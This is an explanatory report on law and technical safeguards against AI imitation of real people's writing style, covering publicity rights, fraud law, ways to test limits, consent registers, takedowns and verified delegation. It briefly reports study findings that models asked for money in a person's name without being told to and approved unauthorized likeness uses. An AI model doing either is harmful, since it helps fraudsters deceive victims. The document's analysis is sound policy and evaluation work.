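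The estate of the comedian George Carlin sued in January 2024 over an hour-long special that the podcast Dudesy had presented as an AI imitation of him. The special used his name, an imitation of his voice and new jokes in his style. After the estate sued, a spokesperson for one of the hosts said the other host had written the jokes. The parties settled that April, and the podcasters agreed to take the special down and not to use Carlin's image, voice or likeness again without permission. A settlement sets no precedent, and the estate had several complaints besides the style of the jokes. But its objection to the use of Carlin's name and voice applied whether a person or a model had written the script.

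### Digital-replica laws mostly leave out writing

Recent laws on digital replicas respond mainly to cloned voices and fake videos. Their definitions determine whether they also cover text:

| Law or proposal | What it covers | Does it cover writing style? |
|---|---|---|
| Tennessee's ELVIS Act (2024) | Name, photograph, voice and likeness | No, but it covers a name used with text |
| NO FAKES bill (US Congress) | Realistic computer-made voice or visual likeness | No |
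| New York section 50-f | Replicas of dead performers, and dead people's names and likenesses | No, but it covers a name used with text |
| California section 3344.1 | Replicas of dead people's voices and appearance, and their names and likenesses | No, but it covers a name used with text |
| Denmark's 2025 proposal | Realistic digital imitations of appearance, voice and other physical characteristics | No |

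Tennessee's act defines a voice as a sound that people can readily attribute to a particular individual, whether it is the real voice or a simulation. The definition does not cover an email that imitates someone's writing style, because the email is text.

The California Assembly's *SB 1111*, an official bill analysis, gives the state's definition of a digital replica. The replica must be readily identifiable as a person's "voice or visual likeness" and form part of a recording, image, audiovisual work or transmission. A text message is a transmission in the ordinary sense, but it contains neither a voice nor a visual likeness.

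Schneider's claim that a 2025 amendment, SB 683, extended section 3344 to digital replicas of living people is doubtful. The title of an April 2025 draft, California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 683* (2025), mentions only injunctive relief (court orders to stop a use), and the Assembly's analysis takes its definition of a digital replica from section 3344.1, which covers dead people. The disagreement hardly matters for writing, since neither version would add style to the list.

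The NO FAKES bill, which Congress had not passed when Rothman wrote about it in April 2026, would create a federal right over digital replicas. Rothman notes that it might not help Angwin, because it covers a voice or visual likeness and not a name alone. Angwin also considers the proposals too narrow. In an essay quoted in FlowingData's *Why sue Grammarly* (2026), she asks for a federal right of publicity to replace the "patchwork of state laws".

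Rothman disagrees that the patchwork leaves such large gaps. She argues that almost every state recognizes some form of the right, and that people overlook many of these laws because they come from court rulings instead of statutes. She objects to the bill mainly because it would let other people authorize a replica without adequate safeguards to ensure that the person depicted had knowingly agreed. A federal law could also displace stronger state protections. Her argument is convincing for people in Angwin's position, whose names appear on a product. But it doesn't help authors who object to imitation that doesn't use their names, which Rothman thinks should generally remain lawful.

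### Impersonation and fraud

Most of the worst uses of imitation don't involve selling anything under the victim's name. Whoever impersonated Rubio wasn't selling a product, and the sender of the Nicholl messages wanted to mislead a family. Laws against impersonation and fraud suit such cases better than the right of publicity does, because they depend on deception or intent to harm.

California Penal Code section 528.5 makes it a crime to credibly impersonate a real person online, without consent, in order to harm, intimidate, threaten or defraud someone. The impersonation is credible if another person reasonably believed it or would have. The victim can also sue. An older offence, summarized in the California Legislature's *SB 11*, covers false impersonation with intent to steal or defraud. Neither offence requires a particular technology. *SB 11* would specify that digital replicas count.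 This is less necessary for text, because a false message in someone's name can already qualify.

Whether an imitation convinces anyone matters under the online law but not under the right of publicity. Matching a person's style is only one way to convince people. If a thief texts Marta's friend from her own phone, the friend may reasonably believe the message is hers even if it includes the apostrophes she usually leaves out. A message from an unknown number might need to sound much more like her. A labelled parody should fall outside the online law, because a reasonable reader wouldn't take it for the real person's words.

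The federal wire fraud law covers schemes that use electronic communications to obtain money or property by deception. Prosecutors in the alleged $129 million scheme against company accountants would not need to show that the emails copied an executive's punctuation. Another federal law makes it a crime to pretend to be a US official and act as one. That law fits the Rubio messages better than a law about commerce does.

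Other laws cover false attribution that doesn't involve theft. Rothman lists false endorsement (under federal trademark law), defamation and false light among the claims that Angwin's lawyers left out. False endorsement requires that consumers be likely to think the person approved the product. Defamation requires a false statement that damages someone's reputation. A forged message in which Marta insults her sister might qualify, but one in which she agrees to mind a dog would not. False light covers misleading portrayals that are highly offensive, though not every state recognizes it.

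An anonymous impostor in another country may never be sued or charged, so these laws are most useful when the victim or the police can trace a payment, an account or a phone.

### Who can be sued

The company that puts a person's name on a product is the clearest target for a lawsuit. Superhuman chose the experts, wrote the interface and charged for the feature. It wouldn't matter much whether the model behind the comments was Superhuman's own or another company's.

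Users can also be liable. Somebody who generates a novel and sells it under a living author's name is using that name to sell a product, whatever software they used. Businesses that use AI tools made by others face a less obvious risk. Schneider gives the example of a financial firm whose chatbot answers as a well-known market analyst. The firm offers that chatbot to its own customers, so it can't expect to pass all the blame to the software's maker. Angwin's lawyer declined to tell Fast Company whether people and organizations that had used Expert Review were legally exposed (*Grammarly is being sued for mimmicking experts without consent*, 2026). Those users would probably not be sued, since most of them received the names and didn't use them to sell anything.

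It is harder to sue the developer of a general-purpose model for what users do with it. A developer that never mentions the novelist hasn't obviously used her name to sell anything, even if the model can write in her style. Tennessee's act can reach some toolmakers, but only if the tool's main purpose is to produce a particular person's photograph, voice or likeness without permission. A general chatbot has other purposes, and the provision doesn't cover writing. It therefore wouldn't cover a service built to produce one named person's prose either, though using that person's name to sell the service could still break the ordinary rules.

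Suits against developers have progressed further when the product imitates sound. In *Lehrman v. Lovo*, a New York federal court let publicity claims proceed in 2025 against a company that had cloned actors' voices from recordings. Jason Isbell and other musicians have sued the music generator Suno for exploiting what they call their identifying attributes, according to Law360's *Jason Isbell Says Suno Exploits Identities Like 'The Borg'*. If a court accepted that a musician's identity includes more than a name and a voice, writers could try a similar argument about their writing style.

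A radio and podcast host's claim that Google imitated his voice with AI shows how slowly courts answer such questions. In July 2026 a federal judge sent the case back to a California state court (Vondran, 2026, *AI Voice Misappropriation Lawsuit Against Google Returns to California State Court*). The judge did not decide whether Google had done anything wrong.

Websites that host user-made characters can also invoke Section 230, a federal law that generally protects sites from liability for content that other people provide. Courts disagree on whether it covers state publicity claims. The protection is also less certain when the site's own model writes the character's replies, because a user who created a bot imitating Marta may have supplied its name and description but not the messages it sends.

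### Private people

The right of publicity protects private people as well as celebrities. Section 3344 and New York's law both cover any living person, and Roberson was not famous when she sued. The commercial-use requirement is usually the obstacle for a private person. For example, if Marta's friend makes a chatbot of her for his own amusement, he hasn't advertised or sold anything.

Companies can profit from private people's names, though, because each name interests somebody. The people-search company Spokeo reached a $10 million preliminary settlement with plaintiffs from nine states, according to Law360's *Spokeo Reaches $10M Settlement In Right Of Publicity Row*. The plaintiffs objected to teaser profiles that used their private information to help sell subscriptions. A company that built a chatbot from Marta's messages and invited her friends to "talk to Marta" for a monthly fee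 would be using her name in a similar way. The settlement suggests that such claims are worth money when enough people bring them together, but it doesn't establish that this use is unlawful.

A person would have less reason to sue alone. California's $750 minimum wouldn't pay for many hours of a lawyer's time, and under the fee rule, a claimant who loses may have to pay the company's costs. In Europe, a private person could instead complain to a data protection regulator, which costs much less than a lawsuit, though that route also has limits.

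### The dead

Sections 50 and 51 of New York's law cover only the living. In 2020 the state added section 50-f, which protects some people for 40 years after death (Herrick, *New York Enacts New Post-Mortem Publicity Rights Law*, 2020). The section covers two groups (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2021). "Deceased personalities" are people whose identity had commercial value, and their heirs can sue over commercial uses of it. "Deceased performers" are actors, singers, dancers and musicians, who are also protected against realistic digital replicas. A novelist can qualify as a deceased personality, but writing novels doesn't make someone a deceased performer.

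According to Counsel Stack's *§ 50-F*, the person must also have been living permanently in New York at death. Times Higher Education's *Grammarly faces lawsuit over AI tool using academics’ identities* reports that Grammarly's experts included both living and dead people, and this requirement excludes some of them. Language Log's *Super Fakehuman grammar everything advice* lists the writer bell hooks as one of the experts. She died in Kentucky in 2021, so her heirs would have to rely on another state's law.

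California protects a dead person's name, voice, signature, photograph and likeness for 70 years, but it also requires that they had commercial value, which a private person's identity seldom has. If Marta died and a stranger made a free chatbot that wrote as her, her sister Jean would probably have no publicity claim in either state. Most families whose relatives became memorial chatbots without agreeing to it face the same problem. Defamation law doesn't help, because in the United States a dead person's family generally can't sue on that person's behalf.

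Longer protection after death would not always serve the dead person's wishes, because someone else would control the rights. Rothman, quoted by Authors Alliance, warns that the NO FAKES bill could in some instances "force the commercialization of the dead" against their own and their families' wishes. A person can use a will to reject imitation after death, but whether that binds an heir who wants to license an imitation depends on the state and on how the will is written.

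## Choosing and testing limits for a given case

The right limit depends on where the imitator gets information about the target and whether anyone can step in before the text reaches readers. The table compares refusal, data minimization and law in four cases. "Before the harm" means before the imitation deceives anyone or goes on sale.

| Case | Can act before the harm | Acts only afterwards | Does nothing | Legitimate use lost |
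|---|---|---|---|---|
| A user asks a hosted model for prose in a famous living author's style | Refusal; removing the author's books from training | Right of publicity, if the seller uses the name; copyright, if the text copies the books | Right of publicity, if nothing points to the author | Writing exercises, labelled parodies, questions about the books |
| A fraudster supplies five emails from a private person | Refusal, if the request or reply reveals the fraud | Fraud and impersonation law | Removing data from training | Drafts in the user's own style, if the model refuses all pasted samples |
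| Someone fine-tunes an open-weight model on a message archive | Limits on access to the archive | Fraud and impersonation law, if the user deceives someone | Refusals by hosted models; removing data from training | Assistants and memorial chatbots that everyone involved agreed to |
| A company sells a chatbot under a real person's name | The model provider's rules, if the company uses a hosted model | Right of publicity | Removing data from training | Labelled parodies and history lessons, if the rules ban all real names |

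Refusing requests and removing training data both protect famous authors most, because a user imitating one may supply only a name. Both also affect harmless users, such as students imitating a style to learn a genre, which Gupta and Ishihara consider a legitimate use. A developer worried mainly about books with false signatures would restrict fewer of these uses by refusing to help with the signature than by refusing to imitate the style.

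In the second case, the five emails supply the style, and the fraudster can leave the purpose out of the request. Many of the models that Shi and colleagues tested refused when asked directly to solicit money in someone's name, but asked for money without being told to when the prompt included a payment account. A filter that checks replies for payment requests might catch such a message even if the prompt looked harmless. Refusing all pasted samples would catch more fraud, but it would also stop people who disguise their own writing to stay anonymous. The best defence may be for the recipient to call a number they already have before sending money.

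There are few ways to stop someone from fine-tuning an open-weight model to imitate a person. Checks by companies that rent out computers don't stop someone who has suitable hardware, and if the user only chats with the model in private, there may be no fraud or impersonation for the law to act on afterwards. It is therefore better to control access to the messages used for fine-tuning.

A company selling a chatbot that imitates a real person has to advertise that person's name, which makes the product easy for the person to find. The prospect of a lawsuit may also deter some companies before launch, though it didn't deter Grammarly. Removing the person's data from training wouldn't help, because even a poor imitation can infringe their rights. A model provider can cut off the company's access, but the company can then switch to an open-weight model.

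### Running the same test before and after

To find out whether a limit works, the tester runs the same imitation test with and without it, keeping the prompts and scoring program the same. The tester also includes a comparison person whom the limit should not affect. The effect is the change in the target's score minus the change in the comparison person's:

effect = (target after − target before) − (comparison after − comparison before)

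Suppose a developer uses unlearning to make a model forget one novelist's books. The comparison person is an equally famous novelist whose books the developer leaves alone. All the numbers in this example are invented. Scores run from 0 to 100, and a higher score means a closer match in style.

| Information in the prompt | Target, before | Target, after | Comparison, before | Comparison, after | Effect |
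|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plot summary only | 40 | 38 | 40 | 38 | 0 |
| Summary and name | 62 | 47 | 61 | 57 | −11 |
| Summary and five samples | 58 | 56 | 57 | 55 | 0 |

The target's score fell by 15 points after unlearning, but the comparison novelist's score also fell by 4, so the estimated effect of unlearning is 11 points rather than 15. This is half of the 22 points that the name originally added. Unlearning did not reduce imitation when the user supplied samples.

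Half of the comparison novelist's 4-point drop seems to reflect a slight general decline in the model's writing, because scores also fell by 2 points when the prompt named nobody. The other 2 points may be chance, or unlearning may have damaged the model's knowledge of similar authors. If unlearning did cause that damage, the formula understates the effect on the target. Subtracting only the general decline would give an effect of 13 points.

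Two novelists are too few for a firm conclusion. A better test would use 40 novelists, choose 20 at random for unlearning, and score many texts for each novelist.

The tester also needs to count the legitimate requests that the model no longer answers adequately because of the limit. Suppose the tester writes 100 such requests about each novelist, including plot summaries, labelled parodies and writing exercises. With the limit in place, adequate answers fall from 94 to 71 for the target and from 95 to 93 for the comparison novelist. The limit therefore accounts for the loss of (94 − 71) − (95 − 93) = 21 adequate answers per 100 legitimate requests about the target. That loss may be acceptable if most imitators give only a name. If most of them own one of her books and can paste in a few pages, the limit brings almost no benefit in return.

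A refusal contains no imitation to score, but the tester should still include it in the total when calculating the pass rate. Suppose 30 of 100 requests produce a passing imitation before the limit is applied. With the limit, the model refuses 60 requests, and 20 of the other 40 produce a passing imitation. The pass rate across all 100 requests falls from 30% to 20%. If the tester counted only answered requests, it would appear to rise from 30% to 50%, even though there are fewer successful imitations.

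### How the result can mislead

If the score depends partly on topic, an effective limit can appear not to work. In Wang and colleagues' test on news, for example, writing samples raised GPT-4o's verification score by only two points, so a limit that removed all the benefit of the samples would hardly have lowered the score.

A change of topic can also make a useless limit look effective. Suppose a novelist always writes about fishing villages, and after unlearning the model no longer sets its imitations of her there. Suppose also that the attribution score falls from 70 to 35 when the model chooses the subject, but only from 58 to 55 when the tester asks both versions of the model for the same fishing-village story. Most of the first drop then came from the change of subject, and the model can still imitate her style for anyone who supplies a plot.

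Copying causes a similar error. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a developer adds a filter that blocks sentences taken from an author's books, and the share of imitations that pass verification falls from 32% to 12%. The tester then masks copied passages in both sets of texts and scores them again. The pass rate is now 11% without the filter and 10% with it. The filter has stopped the copying, which may matter for copyright, but has hardly changed how well the model imitates the author's style.

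A test can also miss data that reaches the model through the prompt instead of the weights. A developer might remove Marta's newspaper interview from the training text and then show that the model can't imitate her when given only her name. It probably couldn't before the removal either, and anyone who connects her messages to the model can still use it to imitate her. The tester should therefore give the model whatever the feared imitator would have, including search tools and connected archives, in both runs.

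### Consent registers

A consent register would record who may imitate a person, for what purpose and until when. A company would check the register before its model answered. The closest published test, in Ren's *Consent as Continuing Governance* (2026), used pictures instead of writing. Ren gave ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Qwen and Kimi a picture of Ren, a licence record and a made-up company's request to use the picture, for example in a skincare advertisement.

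In the main test, the prompt included a rule that any use of a real person's likeness needs that person's valid permission. The systems approved all 60 authorized requests and none of the 300 unauthorized ones. In some of the unauthorized requests, Ren had withdrawn permission or had granted it only for another purpose. Without the rule, the systems wrote the advertising material in 12 of 75 unauthorized cases, while they approved none of the 75 matching cases with the rule. ChatGPT wrote 9 of the 12, each with a caveat about the licence.

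The task changed along with the rule, so this comparison can't isolate the rule's effect. With the rule, the systems only had to decide whether to approve the request, while without it they had to write the advertisement. A model might be more careful when it only has to check permission. Every picture also showed Ren, so there was no other person for comparison.

The systems made a more worrying mistake when there was no licence but the prompt included a record of the picture's origin. They approved 5 of 30 such requests, and 8 of 30 when the record also named the company as the picture's copyright holder. All 13 approvals involved an AI-generated picture that was still recognizably Ren, and each time the systems' stated reason was that an AI-generated image didn't show a real person. A text register could fail in the same way if a system treated AI-written messages in Marta's style as if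 they didn't imitate a real person.

The main argument for a register is that, unlike a ban on real names, it can permit authorized imitation. Ren's systems wrongly held up only 2 of 174 authorized requests and enforced every withdrawal of permission. But Ren wrote the records directly into the prompts, so the test doesn't show whether a company could find the right record or check who had made it. The study also covers only one person, and Ren is involved in a commercial project on authorized AI likenesses.

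Finding the right record would be hardest for private people. If a fraudster pastes in five emails without a name, the system has nobody to look up. The operator must also decide what to do about the many people who never register. Blocking imitation of all of them would protect Marta, but it would stop a class from questioning an imitation of a dead president. The systems Ren tested differed on this too. When permission was missing or the company merely claimed to have it, ChatGPT asked for verification in 23 of 24 cases, while Gemini, Qwen and Kimi mostly blocked the request.

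### Notice and takedown

Under the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a website can avoid liability for users' copyright infringements by removing material after the owner complains. Wellyanto and colleagues suggest a similar "identity infringement" claim for removing unauthorized clones. This would suit a public chatbot that uses someone's name, because a relative could have it removed without first winning a lawsuit.

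The U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026) contains a detailed procedure of this kind, though only for voices and visual likenesses. A site that receives a valid notice would have to remove the material as soon as practical. Sites that mainly host users' uploads would also have to remove later copies with the same digital fingerprint, a code computed from the file. Fingerprint matching would not work for a chatbot that writes new sentences each time. A version of the bill for text would need to cover the chatbot itself, much as the current bill covers products designed mainly to replicate one named person.

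It is hard to stop people from using takedowns to suppress lawful parody and criticism. The bill exempts both and sets a penalty of at least $25,000 for a knowingly false notice. The 2026 version also adds a counter-notice procedure, according to Senator Blackburn's office in *Blackburn, Coons Bipartisan Bill to Protect Individuals and Creators from Deepfakes*. Whoever posted the material could dispute its removal by signing a counter-notice in front of a notary. The site would then have to wait at least 14 days before restoring the material, and could not restore it if the complainant had sued. A parody of a candidate removed a week before an election would therefore stay down until after the vote.

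Meeting the notary requirement also takes time and money, which could discourage people who posted material from contesting a takedown made in bad faith. The RIAA, which represents US record companies, calls the bill a measured approach. It quotes a White House framework that recommends protecting people's voice, likeness "or other identifiable attributes" while preventing abuse that stifles speech. That phrase could include writing style, which the bill leaves out. The omission seems wise, because a takedown right over style alone would let one novelist remove another's work over a disputed resemblance.

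The bill is not law. Senator Ted Cruz blocked it on September 30, 2026 (Raw Story, *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor*, 2026). Even if it covered text, it would do nothing about a clone on someone's own computer or a fraudulent email that only the victim sees.

### Verified delegation

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) defines verified delegation as authorizing an AI agent in a way that lets the recipient verify that they are dealing with an AI agent, whom it acts for and what it has permission to do. Marta's agent might have permission to arrange visits but not to ask for money, and her friend's messaging app could show him both facts.

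Many agents now operate a website or account as if they were the user. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) contrasts this with delegation, in which the agent presents a digital token that identifies both the user and the agent, so the recipient can tell them apart. Wellyanto and colleagues would let an agent act alone only on low-stakes tasks and require the user's approval for contracts or payments. They want separate software to enforce these limits, because people can get around instructions in a prompt.

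The advantage of delegation is that it doesn't depend on detecting imitation. A fraudster with five of Marta's emails might copy her style perfectly but still couldn't produce her authorization. Delegation would also let a legitimate assistant write in her voice without deceiving anyone about who was writing.

However, people's ordinary messages don't carry a token, so a missing one proves little. A fraudster can claim to be Marta herself, and her friend would have no reason to expect a token. The system would stop this only if messages from real people also carried proof of identity, which would make it harder to write anonymously. A thief with her unlocked phone might also be able to authorize an agent in her name.

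Companies have already built parts of such a system for shopping. *Provable Authority* (2026) describes payment protocols from Google, from OpenAI with Stripe, and from Visa. Google's protocol ties the user's signed authorization to the details of a transaction, and other researchers have proposed making each authorization usable only once so that nobody can reuse a copy. A conversation is harder to authorize this way because nobody knows in advance what the agent will need to say. A signed authorization could show that Marta allowed an agent to answer her friend about Saturday, but not that she would agree with its advice to put his dog in kennels.
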